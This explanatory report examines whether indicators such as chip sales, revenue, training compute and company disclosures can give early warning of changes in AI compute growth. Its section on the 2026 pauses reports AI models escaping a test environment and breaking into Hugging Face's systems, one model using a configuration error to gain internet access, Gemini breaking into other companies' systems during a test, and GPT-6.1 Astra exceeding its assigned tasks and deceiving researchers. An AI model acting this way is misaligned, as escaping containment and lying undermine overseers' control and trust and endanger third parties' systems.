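Slower revenue growth is a more ambiguous sign, because either weak demand or a shortage of chips can cause it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, though the estimate was very uncertain. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. If revenue growth slowed while rental prices kept rising, the likely cause would be a shortage of chips. If rental prices fell as revenue growth slowed, weak demand would be more likely, and companies might order fewer chips for the following years.

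### How the indicators did at past changes

Chip-sales growth fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then, the largest change in any of these series. Growth in training compute did not slow to match, and Epoch AI still measured it at fivefold in November 2026. The drop in sales growth was probably a false alarm, although Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of leading closed models since early 2025. The 2023 surge in sales could count as a correct early sign, because capabilities began improving faster about a year later. But growth in training compute did not rise, so the surge could have contributed only indirectly, for example by allowing more experiments.

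Revenue produced a clearer false alarm. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth might have started to slow, from tenfold a year to sevenfold a year since July 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion, and passed $47 billion by May 2026.

Short-term forecasts of supply and spending have been accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected first-quarter capital spending of $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used supply-chain limits to project that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, which implies 18 to 19 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Neither period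 contained a break in the trend, so these forecasts don't show that the method can predict one.

These indicators miss accelerations that don't begin with faster growth in training compute, such as those of 2024 and 2025. They would also give no warning if a developer with enough chips and money chose to pause its training.

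## How decisions by investors and developers change the trend

Chip supply and finance limit how much compute developers can use, but developers decide what to do with it, and they can change their plans much faster than anyone can build a data centre. They can switch to another way of improving models, respond to forecasts of their own progress, stop training at short notice, and choose what to publish. Natural systems such as lakes and predator populations do none of this, so evidence from them offers little guidance here.

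### Switching to a cheaper way of improving models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, from six months earlier. Until then, each full generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Someone who tracked only the compute of OpenAI's main models would have seen the trend reverse.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in the relative returns to pretraining and post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training,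 tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. Epoch AI also estimates, from limited data, that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and Anthropic's models were already better at programming. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, estimates that it had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of $10^{27}$ operations, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend, would have used about half of them for three months.

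Epoch AI expected the switch to be temporary because its advantage shrinks as post-training grows. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling either one would then take the same amount of compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

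That prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its largest training run, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). It is less clear whether compute has returned to its old trend. The chips were Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Each can do about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 35% of capacity, the total would be about $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4.5's estimated $2 \times 10^{26}$ would have reached $2.3 \times 10^{27}$ by Astra's release. The length of the run is a guess, and a longer run or lower-precision arithmetic could bring the total up to the trend.

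### Research compute outside the final run

The compute of a released model also leaves out most of what its developer uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their models:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
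|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without the final run of one video model. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The shares also measure spending instead of computing operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations may be smaller than their share of spending.

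Still, final runs take up a small enough share of the budget that spending on them can move independently of the total. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's research compute spending to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the share for final runs fell from 10% to 5% over the same period, spending on them would drop from $500 million to $450 million, even as the total rose by 80%. Conversely, if a developer's total compute stopped growing, raising the share for final runs from 10% to 50% would keep the published series growing fivefold for another year.

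### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships in past economic data may not survive a change in policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique. A common example is the Phillips curve, which showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher. When governments tried to use it to reduce unemployment, workers and firms came to expect higher inflation and built it into wages and prices, so unemployment no longer fell as before.

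The same problem affects early signs in AI. Suppose that falling orders for memory-making equipment had always preceded slower compute growth. Once investors trusted this sign, they would act on it, and their actions would change the relationship that made it useful.

A believed forecast can push the outcome in either direction. Let $f$ be the published forecast of annual growth, in natural-log units, and let actual growth be

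$$g = a + bf$$

where $b$ measures how strongly people respond. The forecast is correct only if $f = a/(1-b)$. Suppose that everyone expects growth of 1.6, or about fivefold, and that this is correct. A respected forecaster then lowers the forecast to 1.2, or 3.3-fold.

| Response | $a$ | $b$ | Growth after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors spend less | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 (4.1-fold) |
| Investors pay to remove the obstacle | 2.4 | −0.5 | 1.8 (6.0-fold) |

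If investors respond to the warning by spending less, it is partly self-fulfilling, because it causes half of the slowdown it predicted. If they pay to remove the obstacle, the warning is self-defeating, and growth ends up faster than before. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct in many such cases, but only if the forecaster knows how people will respond. Nobody appears to have measured $b$ for AI investment, and even its sign is uncertain.

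If investors respond more sharply to forecasts, more than one forecast can come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if lenders fund the next data centre only when they expect growth above a certain level, either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast could prove correct. As the previous section described, lenders financed chips for Anthropic before its revenue surged. If those chips let Anthropic serve many more customers, the lenders' optimism will have helped bring about the growth they expected. Chip-industry roadmaps also helped bring about the progress they forecast when suppliers prepared for each new generation on schedule.

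Anthropic has also responded to forecasts of an acceleration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that AI models could not yet create their successors without humans but might soon be able to. The company therefore introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If each generation takes four months and the wait delays the next one by the full 14 days, development would take about 12% longer. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would add 50% to 75%.

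These responses make warnings harder to score. A warning counts as a false alarm if people respond by preventing the slowdown, and as a hit if their response causes it. The 2022 forecast of a text shortage may have done a little to prevent the shortage, since any developer worried about one had reason to improve its filtering of web pages. But it also underestimated how much usable text already existed.

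### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop for safety reasons unrelated to chips, money or returns. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI cited both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

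In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, tightened security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help, but in internal tests the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

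On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. The delay was still in force in early December. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

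So far, these interruptions have been too short to stand out in the data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay leaves it 17% below the old trend, a smaller gap than the factor of 1.65 by which a typical model in the earlier examples lay above or below the line. On the ECI, six weeks of growth is about 1.6 points, close to the scatter assumed for new records. A single delay lowers the level of the trend but doesn't change its later growth rate. If every one-year generation took six weeks longer, however, growth would fall from fivefold to about 4.2-fold a year. Industry-wide records would be affected even less if other developers kept going.

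### Whether anyone could have foreseen the pauses

No growth series had weakened in a way that pointed to these decisions. The ECI kept rising in a straight line until September, and OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for acting urgently. Fast growth would also have been a poor predictor of the pauses, because it had continued for more than two years without one.

Incident reports gave only a little warning of the pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If its two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, the pause began by 4 August, at most two weeks after the disclosure. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source saying the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safe scaling, but the pause may already have begun by then.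 OpenAI had never paused for safety before, so its record could not be used to estimate how often an incident leads to a pause.

The other reports are hard to score. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists security incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September. Anthropic's report of 30 July came more than three months before its pretraining delay. It would count as a false alarm for that delay with a one-month window but as a hit with a six-month window, even though Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

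A company's safety policy can show which test results would make it hold back. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model might cross the Critical threshold. Someone who knew the threshold and had the test results could have anticipated this, but outsiders could not test an unreleased model. Anthropic's case was harder to predict from existing rules, because the company chose to require a higher standard than it could then meet. Amodei's public statements were a better hint. In September, about two months before pretraining was due to start, he had called for the industry to slow down, though he could have made that call without delaying his own company's model.

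### Export controls

Governments can intervene just as suddenly. In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its most powerful AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The requirement took effect immediately, and broader rules followed in October. Earlier restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei made further controls more likely, but nobody could have predicted the date from Nvidia's sales growth.

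The export rules limited China's supply of chips only gradually. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to meet the rules by exchanging data more slowly, and the government restricted those chips too a year later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers also brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI compute in China, so a count of legal sales alone would miss much of the supply. Epoch AI also found signs of smuggling in trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

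Chinese companies have also turned to domestic chips, but at a smaller scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Someone who knew the date of the 2022 rules would still have had to predict all of these responses to forecast China's compute.

### What companies publish, and when

Outsiders can't use a sign until they know about it, so any delay in disclosure adds to the time that statistical detection takes. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed it only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on the last day of the month in which the work should have begun.

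Unpublished results can also make a series look flatter or smoother than it is. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. An analyst who assumed that no larger run existed would see a plateau from that date, although Astra may well have been larger. A cancelled release can be missing from the series entirely. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. Even if no other developer had set a record in between, that gap would be far shorter than the six months or so needed for a gap to be unusual in the earlier calculations.

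Companies have reasons to hide both good and bad news. News of a weak training run could hurt fundraising, while details of a strong one could help competitors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies. But as long as disclosure is voluntary, each company chooses which measures to publish and when.

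Stock-market listings may help because financial reports can reveal a fall in total spending, though they don't necessarily show how much compute went into a particular model. Denain and Wu took their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published before going public, and expected more data from listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027.

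### Decisions that are visible years ahead

Large investments are much easier to foresee than pauses. Developers and their suppliers sign long contracts, publish spending plans and build on sites that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI based its forecast for GPT-6 partly on OpenAI's plans for new chips and large clusters, including the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That forecast came almost a year before Astra's release, much earlier than any warning of the 2026 pauses. But the forecast was fairly modest, since Epoch AI predicted only that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

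Construction plans also show whether the trend can physically continue. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month by the end of 2027. Six months at that capacity would provide about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations, almost exactly what fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require by then. A single planned site could therefore keep the trend going if one developer used all of it for half a year.

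Existing commitments do little to prevent a short pause. At $3 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $100 million, or 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The cost may be lower because the company can use the chips for other work. A pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford because lenders and landlords would still expect payment. A pause that long would probably be visible in contracts and construction schedules.
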